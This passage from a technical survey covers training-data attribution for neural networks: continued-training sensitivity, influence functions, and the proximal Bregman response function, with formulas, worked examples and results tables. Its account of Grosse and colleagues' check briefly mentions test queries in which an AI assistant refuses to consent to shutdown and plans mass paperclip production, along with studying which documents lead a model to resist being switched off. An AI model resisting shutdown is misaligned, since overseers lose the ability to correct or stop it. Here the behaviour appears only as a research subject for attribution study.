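Longer continuations can also serve as a reference in their own right. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) considers someone who downloads an open model. This person has the final weights and perhaps the data, but has no checkpoints and can't rerun the training program, so they have no practical way to test how much an example contributed during training. Wei, Padhi and colleagues propose asking instead how sensitive the finished model is to the example if training continues.

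They answer it with two continuations from the final weights $\theta^f$, one on the full data $\mathcal{D}$ and one on the data without example $i$, written $\mathcal{D}_{-i}$. The sensitivity is

$$a_i=\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[f(\theta^f+\Delta\theta(\mathcal{D}_{-i},\xi))-f(\theta^f+\Delta\theta(\mathcal{D},\xi))\big],$$

where $f$ is the model's output on a query, $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the weights during the continuation and $\xi$ is the random order of the data. Subtracting the second output is necessary because few neural networks have fully converged. Their output would change with more training even if nobody removed anything. The average over $\xi$ removes the noise from the order of the data.

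Unlike the tail-patch test, this procedure removes an example, and it can run for any number of steps. It still differs from retraining from scratch because the final weights already reflect the example, and a short continuation may not undo what the model learned from it. The two procedures end with the same weights for simple models whose loss has a single lowest point, but generally not for neural networks.

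Wei, Padhi and colleagues also show how the common attribution methods relate to further training. If the continuation is short, the change in the weights is small, and they approximate the loss on the data by a quadratic formula. Write $R$ for the total loss, $H$ for its curvature matrix and $\mu$ for the damping. The continuation then approximately minimises

$$\nabla R^{\top}\Delta\theta+\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}H\,\Delta\theta+\tfrac{\mu}{2}\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2 .$$

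The last term keeps the weights close to where they started. Without the curvature term, the best change is $-\nabla R/\mu$, and removing an example shifts it by $g_i/\mu$. Multiplying this shift by the query gradient gives $g_q^{\top}g_i/\mu$, the gradient dot product scaled by $1/\mu$. With the curvature term, the same steps give $g_q^{\top}(H+\mu I)^{-1}g_i$, the influence function. Both methods therefore approximate the same experiment, and when the damping $\mu$ is large, the influence function is close to the scaled gradient dot product.

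To test the approximations, they used four tabular datasets, an image classifier (ResNet-9) and a BERT model fine-tuned to classify sentences as positive or negative. For the image and text models, they chose 50 training examples and 100 test examples. They left out one of the 50 training examples at a time and continued training with 100 different seeds, for a total of 5,000 continuations per model. They compared the measured sensitivities with each method's scores by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are proportional and about 0 when they are unrelated.

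The gradient dot product agreed well with short continuations on some of the data, but this agreement decayed with further training. Influence functions that solve for the curvature correction iteratively were steadier and sometimes improved with more training, but their agreement never reached the dot product's peak. Wei, Padhi and colleagues suggest that the curvature helps over longer distances, though the approximation may not be especially good at any point. This pattern is expected under the tail-patch objection, because a test with few steps favours the dot product.

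Agreement was much lower for the image classifier and BERT than for the tabular data, and Wei, Padhi and colleagues concede that the methods may not approximate further training at all for those two models. This is discouraging for large language models, which are far larger than BERT. More seeds improved the agreement in every case, and 10 or 20 seeds gave most of the gain. A developer who copied the design with 10 seeds would need 500 continuations for 50 examples, which is feasible for a small model if each continuation is short.

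### How long predicted effects last

In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023), Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues had already studied why the predictions decay. They examined five assumptions behind influence methods and found ways around four of them. They could not repair the remaining one, which is that changing an example's weight by a small amount $\varepsilon$ changes the model's final weights by a proportionally small amount.

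The difficulty is that reweighting an example also changes every later training step. TracIn adds up the dot products from separate checkpoints and so leaves out this knock-on effect. Schioppa and colleagues derive the missing term. They then bound how far apart the original run and the reweighted run can be after $T$ steps:

$$\lVert\theta_{\varepsilon,T}-\theta_{0,T}\rVert\;\le\;C\,\varepsilon\,S\,\big(1+e^{2AS}\big),\qquad S=\sum_{s<T}\eta_s .$$

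Here $S$ is the sum of the learning rates so far, $C$ measures how strongly the reweighting alters the gradient, and $A$ limits how quickly the loss and its gradient can change as the weights move. The exponential matters most. The factor in brackets is about 2.2 when $AS$ is 0.1, 8.4 when $AS$ is 1, and 404 when $AS$ is 3. Doubling the length of a run at a constant learning rate can therefore far more than double the possible divergence.

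This is an upper limit, and an actual run may stay well below it. In experiments with BERT and ResNet models, Schioppa and colleagues found that the sensitivity of the weights did grow faster than the number of steps. The influence estimates followed the reweighted run for only a limited time, then predicted the loss less accurately. This happened even with all randomness removed from training, so averaging over seeds would not have fixed it.

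They conclude that influence functions predict what happens when a developer fine-tunes the finished model on reweighted data for a limited number of steps. They used this to correct a model's wrong predictions with only a few steps on the examples that influence functions ranked highest. On this view, a tail-patch test measures influence functions on the kind of prediction they can make, and its results are a poor guide to how well they would predict the effects of retraining from scratch.

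*Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data* (2024) disputes how general the limit is and derives a less pessimistic bound, in which how well influence functions work depends on the size of an example's gradient. If that is right, some examples stay predictable for more steps than others, and a single safe step count for all of them would be misleading. Neither analysis gives developers a reliable step count for a large language model.

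In Speck and Shepard's runs, the effect of the passage itself seemed to vanish. Schioppa and colleagues describe a loss of predictive accuracy instead, where effects may persist or even grow, but in ways the estimate no longer predicts. Both can happen in a long continuation, so a failed prediction after thousands of steps doesn't by itself show which one occurred.

### Ablations at the end of training

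For decisions about whole sources of text, a developer can continue training for much longer. DATE-LM's pretraining task, which trains for 200 steps on selected data, is a short example. Matlin and colleagues recommend a larger experiment, the end-of-training ablation, to test an uncertain attribution before a big run. They take the method from Blakeney and colleagues (2024), who improved models by giving certain domains a larger share of the data in the last phase of training.

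In such an ablation, the developer trains several copies of the same late checkpoint to the end, leaving out a different source each time. If attribution scores suggest that mathematics forums support a model's arithmetic, the copy that finishes training without them should do worse on arithmetic tests. Matlin and colleagues also want the developer to check other abilities, safety and general language modelling, so that a gain on one test doesn't hide a loss on another.

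If the last phase is a tenth of the run, each ablation of Olmo 3 32B would cost about \$275,000 by the earlier estimate. A full subset test on that tenth, with 100 random halves and five seeds each, would cost about \$69 million instead of \$690 million. Its LDS would be based on retrained models, but would cover only the last tenth of the data.

The result also depends on what the model had already learned by that checkpoint. A source from which it learned basic grammar early on might look useless in the final phase, while a source of difficult mathematics might look more valuable than it would have been at the start. A developer deciding what to add next needs to know a source's value at this stage. Someone who wants to know where an existing ability came from would also have to branch from earlier checkpoints, and each earlier branch takes more compute.

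## The proximal Bregman response function

Wei, Padhi and colleagues needed a second continuation to separate the effect of a missing example from the effect of further training. An older approach, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), changes the training objective so that only the missing example causes the finished model to change. Juhan Bae, Roger Grosse and three colleagues introduced it in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* while trying to find out why influence functions predict the results of leave-one-out retraining well for simple models and badly for neural networks.

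### Five differences between influence functions and retraining

They traced the mismatch to five sources.

1. **Warm start.** Retraining begins from random weights, while an influence function describes a small move away from the finished ones. A neural network has many equally good sets of weights, and the one it reaches depends on where it began.
2. **Proximity.** Damping penalises distance from the finished weights, and ordinary retraining has no such penalty.
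3. **Non-convergence.** Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its lowest point, so continuing without the example mostly shows what more training does.
4. **Linearisation.** An influence function extrapolates along a straight line from the finished weights.
5. **Solver.** Nobody can compute the inverse curvature of a large network exactly, so programs approximate it.

Bae and colleagues call the first three sources "gaps", meaning differences between the answers to two different questions, and the last two "errors", meaning inaccuracies in answering a single question.

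To measure the sources, they picked 20 training examples at random for each network and ran six experiments per example, each differing from the one before it by a single change. They retrained from the original random weights without the example, continued training from the finished weights without it, added the damping penalty, switched to the PBRF objective, replaced that objective with its linearized version, and finally computed the influence estimate with LiSSA, which approximates the inverse curvature in many small steps. The table gives the average distance between the networks' outputs on the training data from one experiment to the next.

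| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Small network, concrete strength | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| ResNet-20, handwritten digits | 4.43 | 4.06 | 4.94 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Autoencoder, handwritten digits | 20.7 | 14.3 | 11.4 | 0.000 | 0.31 |
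| Two-layer transformer, English text | 57.9 | 30.8 | 61.7 | 5.0 | 3.3 |

Distances in different rows aren't comparable, because the models have different kinds of output. Within each neural network's row, the gaps are far larger than the errors. The two errors matter most for the transformer, the only language model in the study. They make up about 5% of its total, compared with about 0.02% for ResNet-20.

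The size of each source also depends on the set-up. In a small network trained on digits, increasing the network's width reduced the linearisation error, and longer training reduced the non-convergence gap. Stronger damping reduced both but increased the proximity gap.

### The objective and its three terms

Let $\theta^f$ be the finished weights, $N$ the number of training examples, $y_i$ the model's output on example $i$ and $L_i$ the loss on it. To remove example $m$, the PBRF takes the weights that minimise

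$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i\big(y_i(\theta),\,y_i(\theta^f)\big)\;-\;\varepsilon\,L_m(\theta)\;+\;\frac{\mu}{2}\,\lVert\theta-\theta^f\rVert^2,\qquad \varepsilon=\frac1N .$$

The first term replaces the training loss. It penalises any change in the model's predictions on the training data, and it uses the Bregman divergence to measure that change:

$$D_i(y,y^f)=L_i(y)-L_i(y^f)-\nabla L_i(y^f)^{\top}(y-y^f).$$

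The Bregman divergence is the actual change in the loss minus the change predicted by a linear approximation. For the usual losses it is never negative, and it is zero when the output stays the same. The finished weights therefore minimise the first term even if training stopped early.

For a language model, the divergence measures how far the next-token probabilities have moved from the finished model's. If the finished model gave two words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the new weights give them 0.6 and 0.4, the penalty is about 0.02 nats. The formula doesn't depend on which word actually came next, so in effect the finished model's own predictions become the training targets.

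The second term subtracts the removed example's loss, which cancels its share of the training average. Adding the loss instead would show the effect of including another copy of the example. The third term is the damping penalty, with strength $\mu$.

The slope of the solution at $\varepsilon = 0$ gives a straight-line approximation of the PBRF,

$$\theta_{\text{PBRF}}-\theta^f\;\approx\;\varepsilon\,(G+\mu I)^{-1}g_m ,$$

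where $g_m$ is the gradient of the example's loss and $G$ is the Gauss–Newton matrix, a version of the curvature matrix that treats the network's outputs as linear in the weights. This is the damped influence function that researchers use on language models.

### A regression with one weight

Take a model that multiplies its input by a single weight to make a prediction. Its loss is half the squared difference between prediction and target, and it has 100 training examples whose squared inputs average 1. One example has an input of 2, and the finished model's prediction for it is 0.5 too high. The damping is 0.1, and removing one example in 100 means that $\varepsilon = 0.01$. If $\Delta$ is the change in the weight, the PBRF minimises

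$$\tfrac12\Delta^2-0.01\cdot\tfrac12(0.5+2\Delta)^2+\tfrac{0.1}{2}\Delta^2 .$$

Setting the slope to zero gives $1.1\Delta = 0.01(1+4\Delta)$, so $\Delta = 0.01/1.06 \approx 0.00943$. The influence function omits the $4\Delta$ term, which comes from the curvature of the removed example's own loss, and gives $0.01/1.1 \approx 0.00909$. The linearisation error is about 4%. The weight increases, so a prediction that was already too high gets slightly worse, as expected when the example no longer corrects it.

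Now suppose that training stopped early, so the full-data loss still has a gradient of 0.2 at the finished weight and the best weight is 0.2 lower. Undamped warm-start retraining without the example solves $0.2+\Delta = 0.01(1+4\Delta)$, so $\Delta \approx -0.198$. Nearly all of this change comes from further training, since continuing on all the data would have moved the weight by −0.2. The PBRF stays at 0.00943 because its objective doesn't include the leftover gradient.

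The PBRF still differs from the leave-one-out effect for a run of the original length. Suppose the weight started 1 above its best value and training brought it down in many tiny steps to 0.2 above. Without the example, the same run would have left the weight 0.0149 higher.

| Experiment | Change in the weight |
|---|---|
| Repeat the original run without the example | +0.0149 |
| Continue to convergence without the example | −0.198 |
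| The same, with damping | −0.179 |
| Continue to convergence without and with the example, and subtract | +0.0021 |
| PBRF | +0.0094 |
| Influence function | +0.0091 |

Early in the run, the prediction for the example was 2.1 too high, so the example pulled the weight down much harder than it does at the end. The PBRF includes only the final pull. The difference between two full continuations is smaller than the PBRF's effect because, by then, the prediction is only about 0.1 too high. So further training changes the example's effect and also adds a nuisance to it.

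### Evidence from small networks

Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates with three references for five networks trained on a tenth of the MNIST handwritten digits. For each of 20 removed examples, they predicted the change in loss on a test image and then measured it. The table gives Pearson correlations, except in the last column, which gives the rank correlation for the PBRF.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Warm start | PBRF | PBRF, rank correlation |
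|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

With only 20 removals, most of the correlations with retraining from scratch are indistinguishable from zero, but the high PBRF correlations are too high to be due to chance. LeNet's drop from a Pearson correlation of 0.93 to a rank correlation of 0.52 suggests that a few large effects produced much of the Pearson correlation. The order of the examples with smaller effects was harder to predict, and that order matters for the LDS.

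The comparison with retraining was harsh. It used a single run from scratch for each removed example, and each run lasted one and a half times as long as the original training and followed the original batch order only for its first two thirds. If the extra training shifted the result equally for every removed example, it wouldn't lower the correlation, but in a neural network its effect varies from run to run and can easily be larger than the effect of removing one digit. Mlodozeniec and colleagues' later comparison with hundreds of seeds suggests that some of the apparent difference between the two questions was seed noise.

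Bae and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't use the PBRF objective. They continued training twice, with and without the example, and took the difference between the resulting weights, as Wei, Padhi and colleagues did two years later. On four small datasets, the correlation with influence estimates was 0.52 to 0.92 for this method, 0.05 to 0.44 for a single warm-start continuation, and 0.85 to 0.98 for the PBRF.

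Bae et al. (2022) tested the practical value of the PBRF on a set of digit images, a random tenth of which they had given random labels. They ranked the images by how much removing each one would change the loss on that same image. Checking the top 20% by PBRF score found over 80% of the wrong labels, and influence functions did similarly well. This task doesn't require exact leave-one-out effects, though finding mislabelled digits is far easier than explaining what a language model writes.

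### The check at 810 million weights

When Grosse and colleagues first applied influence functions to large language models in 2023, they checked EK-FAC against the PBRF instead of retraining. They considered retraining too expensive and, following Bae and colleagues, a poor match for what influence functions approximate.

The first tests used small networks, for which the PBRF objective could be minimised accurately. EK-FAC and LiSSA correlated with the PBRF about equally well, and both did better than the gradient dot product. EK-FAC was orders of magnitude faster over several queries because it computes its curvature estimate once and reuses it, whereas LiSSA has to start again for every query.

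They then repeated the test on a language model with 810 million weights, using 500 training sequences and five queries. In one query, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down, and in another it plans to mass-produce paperclips. For each query, they correlated the influence estimates with the changes in the log-probability of the assistant's reply under the PBRF, then averaged the correlations. The methods ranked in the same order as on the small networks. The sequences that EK-FAC ranked highest also clearly shared words with the queries, while those that the gradient dot product ranked highest had no noticeable relation to them.

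The reference was approximate. Minimising the PBRF objective for a large model is a noisy optimisation problem, and Grosse and colleagues weren't confident of solving it accurately. They ran many steps of the Adam optimizer and treated the result as the PBRF. An unfinished optimisation probably favours the dot product, as other tests with few training steps do, so it probably doesn't explain why EK-FAC did better. A small difference between EK-FAC and LiSSA would be harder to trust.

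The PBRF also takes little compute only if each optimisation is short. Bae and colleagues ran each one for half as many passes over the data as the original training. At that length, 500 examples take as much compute as 250 full training runs, the same as the subset test. If a thousandth of a run per example were enough, the 500 examples would cost about \$1.4 million for Olmo 3 32B, but nobody has shown that it is enough.

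This check seems to be the largest published against the PBRF. Grosse and colleagues also studied models of 6.4, 22 and 52 billion weights, but they didn't compare those models' scores with the PBRF. The top-ranked documents for these models looked quite different from the small model's. For the largest model, they also split each layer's curvature matrices into two blocks to save memory. They tested this simplification against ordinary EK-FAC scores on the 810-million-weight model and found only a slight loss of accuracy. All the checks supporting the 52-billion-weight model's scores were therefore done on a model 64 times smaller.

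### Is the test circular?

Bae and colleagues derived the PBRF by changing the retraining objective step by step until the damped influence function was a linear approximation of the resulting response. This removes three of the five sources of mismatch by definition. The rise in correlation from 0.09 to 0.81 when the reference changes from retraining to the PBRF is partly a result of this construction, and it isn't evidence that influence functions predict retraining.

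The damping makes the problem worse, because the same constant appears in both the influence function and the PBRF. With damping of 10 instead of 0.1 in the one-weight example, the PBRF moves the weight by 0.000912 and the influence function predicts 0.000909. The error falls from about 4% to 0.4%, but the predicted effect also shrinks to a tenth of its former size. A researcher can improve agreement with the PBRF by raising the damping, without learning anything more about the training data.

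The PBRF also favors methods that use curvature, since the curvature comes from its first term. With modest damping, a gradient dot product will normally score worse than these methods. A method that predicts real training runs better than influence functions do could also score worse. For example, MAGIC predicts retrained copies of GPT-2 far better than EK-FAC does. If the PBRF had been the reference, MAGIC would have scored lower for correctly predicting how the real run departed from it.

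Bae and colleagues can reasonably reply that they proposed the PBRF as a gold standard for evaluating influence function approximations, which is a narrower purpose than evaluating attribution in general. An engineer tests an equation solver against the exact solution, even if the equations describe the world badly. Likewise, someone who changes the solver in an influence method needs to know whether the solver got better. Seed noise and the three gaps can hide that improvement in a comparison with retraining.

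The agreement was not guaranteed. The PBRF lets the network respond nonlinearly to the change, so the linear estimate could have been far off, as LeNet's rank correlation shows. The subtraction experiment provides separate evidence for the result because it uses the ordinary training loss without a damping penalty, though it also starts from the trained weights.

The reply doesn't cover the way people use the scores. A developer who wants to know which documents led a model to resist being switched off is asking about training, and Grosse and colleagues say they didn't test how well the PBRF captures the training phenomena they care about. There is evidence that the PBRF agrees with retraining on one coarse comparison. EK-FAC beats the gradient dot product at predicting the PBRF, and in the test by Li and colleagues, the curvature-based methods also beat it at predicting the results of retraining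 GPT-2 small. No published experiment seems to show whether the PBRF and retraining agree on closer comparisons, such as EK-FAC against LoGRA. Ranking half a dozen methods both ways on GPT-2 small would settle much of this argument with a modest amount of compute.

### Early training and large removals

The PBRF leaves out the history of the training run. When $\varepsilon = 1/N$, the removed example appears in both the first and the second term, and the nonlinear parts of its loss cancel. This leaves a constant push on the model's output for that text, away from the correct words and as strong as the finished model's remaining error on them. If the model already predicts a text almost perfectly, the push is close to zero. For example, Zhang and colleagues' models had memorized a news item in capital letters. Retraining without that item had a large effect, but the PBRF would show almost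 no effect from removing it if the model had become certain of every word.

Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss changes that depend on several parts of a network developing together. Their example is the induction head, a mechanism that lets a model continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. Training documents that helped build such a mechanism may have no measurable influence once it exists, because no small change to the finished weights would undo it.

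"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" measured the influence of several passages on a 52-billion-parameter model's response to a request to translate English into Chinese. A passage that gives each English sentence before its Chinese translation had an influence of 0.116, compared with 0.030 when the order was reversed and 0.020 when only the Chinese was included. The paper suggests that a network represents the words it has read in its lower layers and the words it is about to predict in its upper ones, so learning in one order doesn't carry over to the other. It also says that a model might still learn across orders through nonlinear processes during training that influence functions can't detect. Comparing influence estimates with the PBRF can't show which explanation is right, because the PBRF is local too.

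Removing a large share of the data is a separate difficulty. Bae and colleagues removed between 10% and 90% of a small network's training data and found that the linearisation error rose sharply with the share removed, and that the warm-start gap also grew. The one-weight model shows the rise in linearisation error. Suppose that 20 of its 100 examples are identical to the one removed earlier.

| Copies removed | PBRF | Influence function |
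|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0094 | 0.0091 |
| 10 | 0.143 | 0.091 |
| 20 | 0.667 | 0.182 |

The influence function multiplies the effect of one copy by the number of copies, whereas the PBRF accounts for each removal leaving less data to counteract the next. So a check on single examples, such as the one on a model with 810 million weights, gives little assurance that the two would agree when a tenth of a corpus is deleted. A developer could compute the PBRF for a whole group, but the optimisation would still start from weights trained on the group.

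### Better solvers and other local targets

If the PBRF is a useful reference, methods that approximate its curvature more closely should also give better attributions. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) note that this isn't guaranteed, because influence functions rest on assumptions that neural networks violate. They separated the simplifications in K-FAC, the method that EK-FAC refines. K-FAC replaces the true curvature with the Gauss–Newton matrix, ignores interactions between layers, and treats a layer's incoming signals as independent of the gradients at its output.

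Hong and colleagues tested these steps on small networks trained on 1,617 tiny images of digits, and better approximations consistently gave better influence scores. Most of the drop in score quality came from K-FAC's estimates of how strongly the loss curves in each direction, which EK-FAC corrects. They also describe ASTRA, a newer solver that starts from EK-FAC and refines the answer in small steps, and report that it improves attribution accuracy across several kinds of network.

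The benefit may not carry over to language models. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, left out the EK-FAC correction in their experiments on GPT-2-type models because, in their experience, it didn't clearly improve attribution. They compressed the gradients and scaled them to equal length, which may lose some of the detail that the correction restores. The models and tests also differ, so the two results don't directly conflict, but they suggest that a more accurate solver isn't always worth the extra computation.

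*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* avoids inverting the curvature matrix. Its method takes random steps around the trained weights, with a pull back towards them that acts as damping, and records the losses on the training example and the query at each step. The score measures how the two losses vary together. If they rise and fall together, the example helps the model with the query. The first-order part of the score is the damped influence function, and the rest comes from higher-order terms in the loss that a linear approximation misses. The score describes an average over many nearby models, whereas the PBRF describes a single set of weights.

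On an image classifier with about two million weights, this method matched EK-FAC's LDS and did slightly better when the dataset was small, but it took about five times as long. On larger Pythia language models, retraining would have taken too much compute, so the comparison covered only running times, where the method was up to 100 times faster than EK-FAC. As with EK-FAC, the accuracy of the scores is unknown at the model sizes where the method is most attractive.

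All these targets are local to one finished model, unlike the distributional target that Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose. Local targets suit someone who wants to know how a particular model would respond to a small change.

*Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) controls a language model's output by shifting the model's internal activations towards those of example texts that express a concept, such as truthfulness. It uses influence scores to decide which examples should count most. Under the paper's interpretation of the PBRF, an example scores highly if giving it more weight would strengthen the concept while barely disturbing the model's other predictions, which is what someone steering a model wants. The method outperformed earlier ones of its type on several tasks, including reducing toxic output. These results show that the scores are useful for steering, but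 the paper didn't test whether they match the PBRF or retraining.

Sindlinger and colleagues used a more direct method, retraining. For grammatical patterns, such as a reflexive like "himself", they trained one model with the sentences that contained the pattern and another with every such sentence filtered out of the training data. Comparing the two models shows whether the pattern was learned from those sentences. They then checked whether influence methods ranked the sentences highly for queries that depend on the pattern. They did the same for facts about the world.

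On average the top-ranked examples were relevant, but they didn't always contain the pattern or fact in question. The results varied with the type of knowledge, the size of the model and the method. The training sets ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, so the models tested were still small. The test measures whether a method finds a known group of sentences, so a method could pass it while misjudging how much each sentence mattered.
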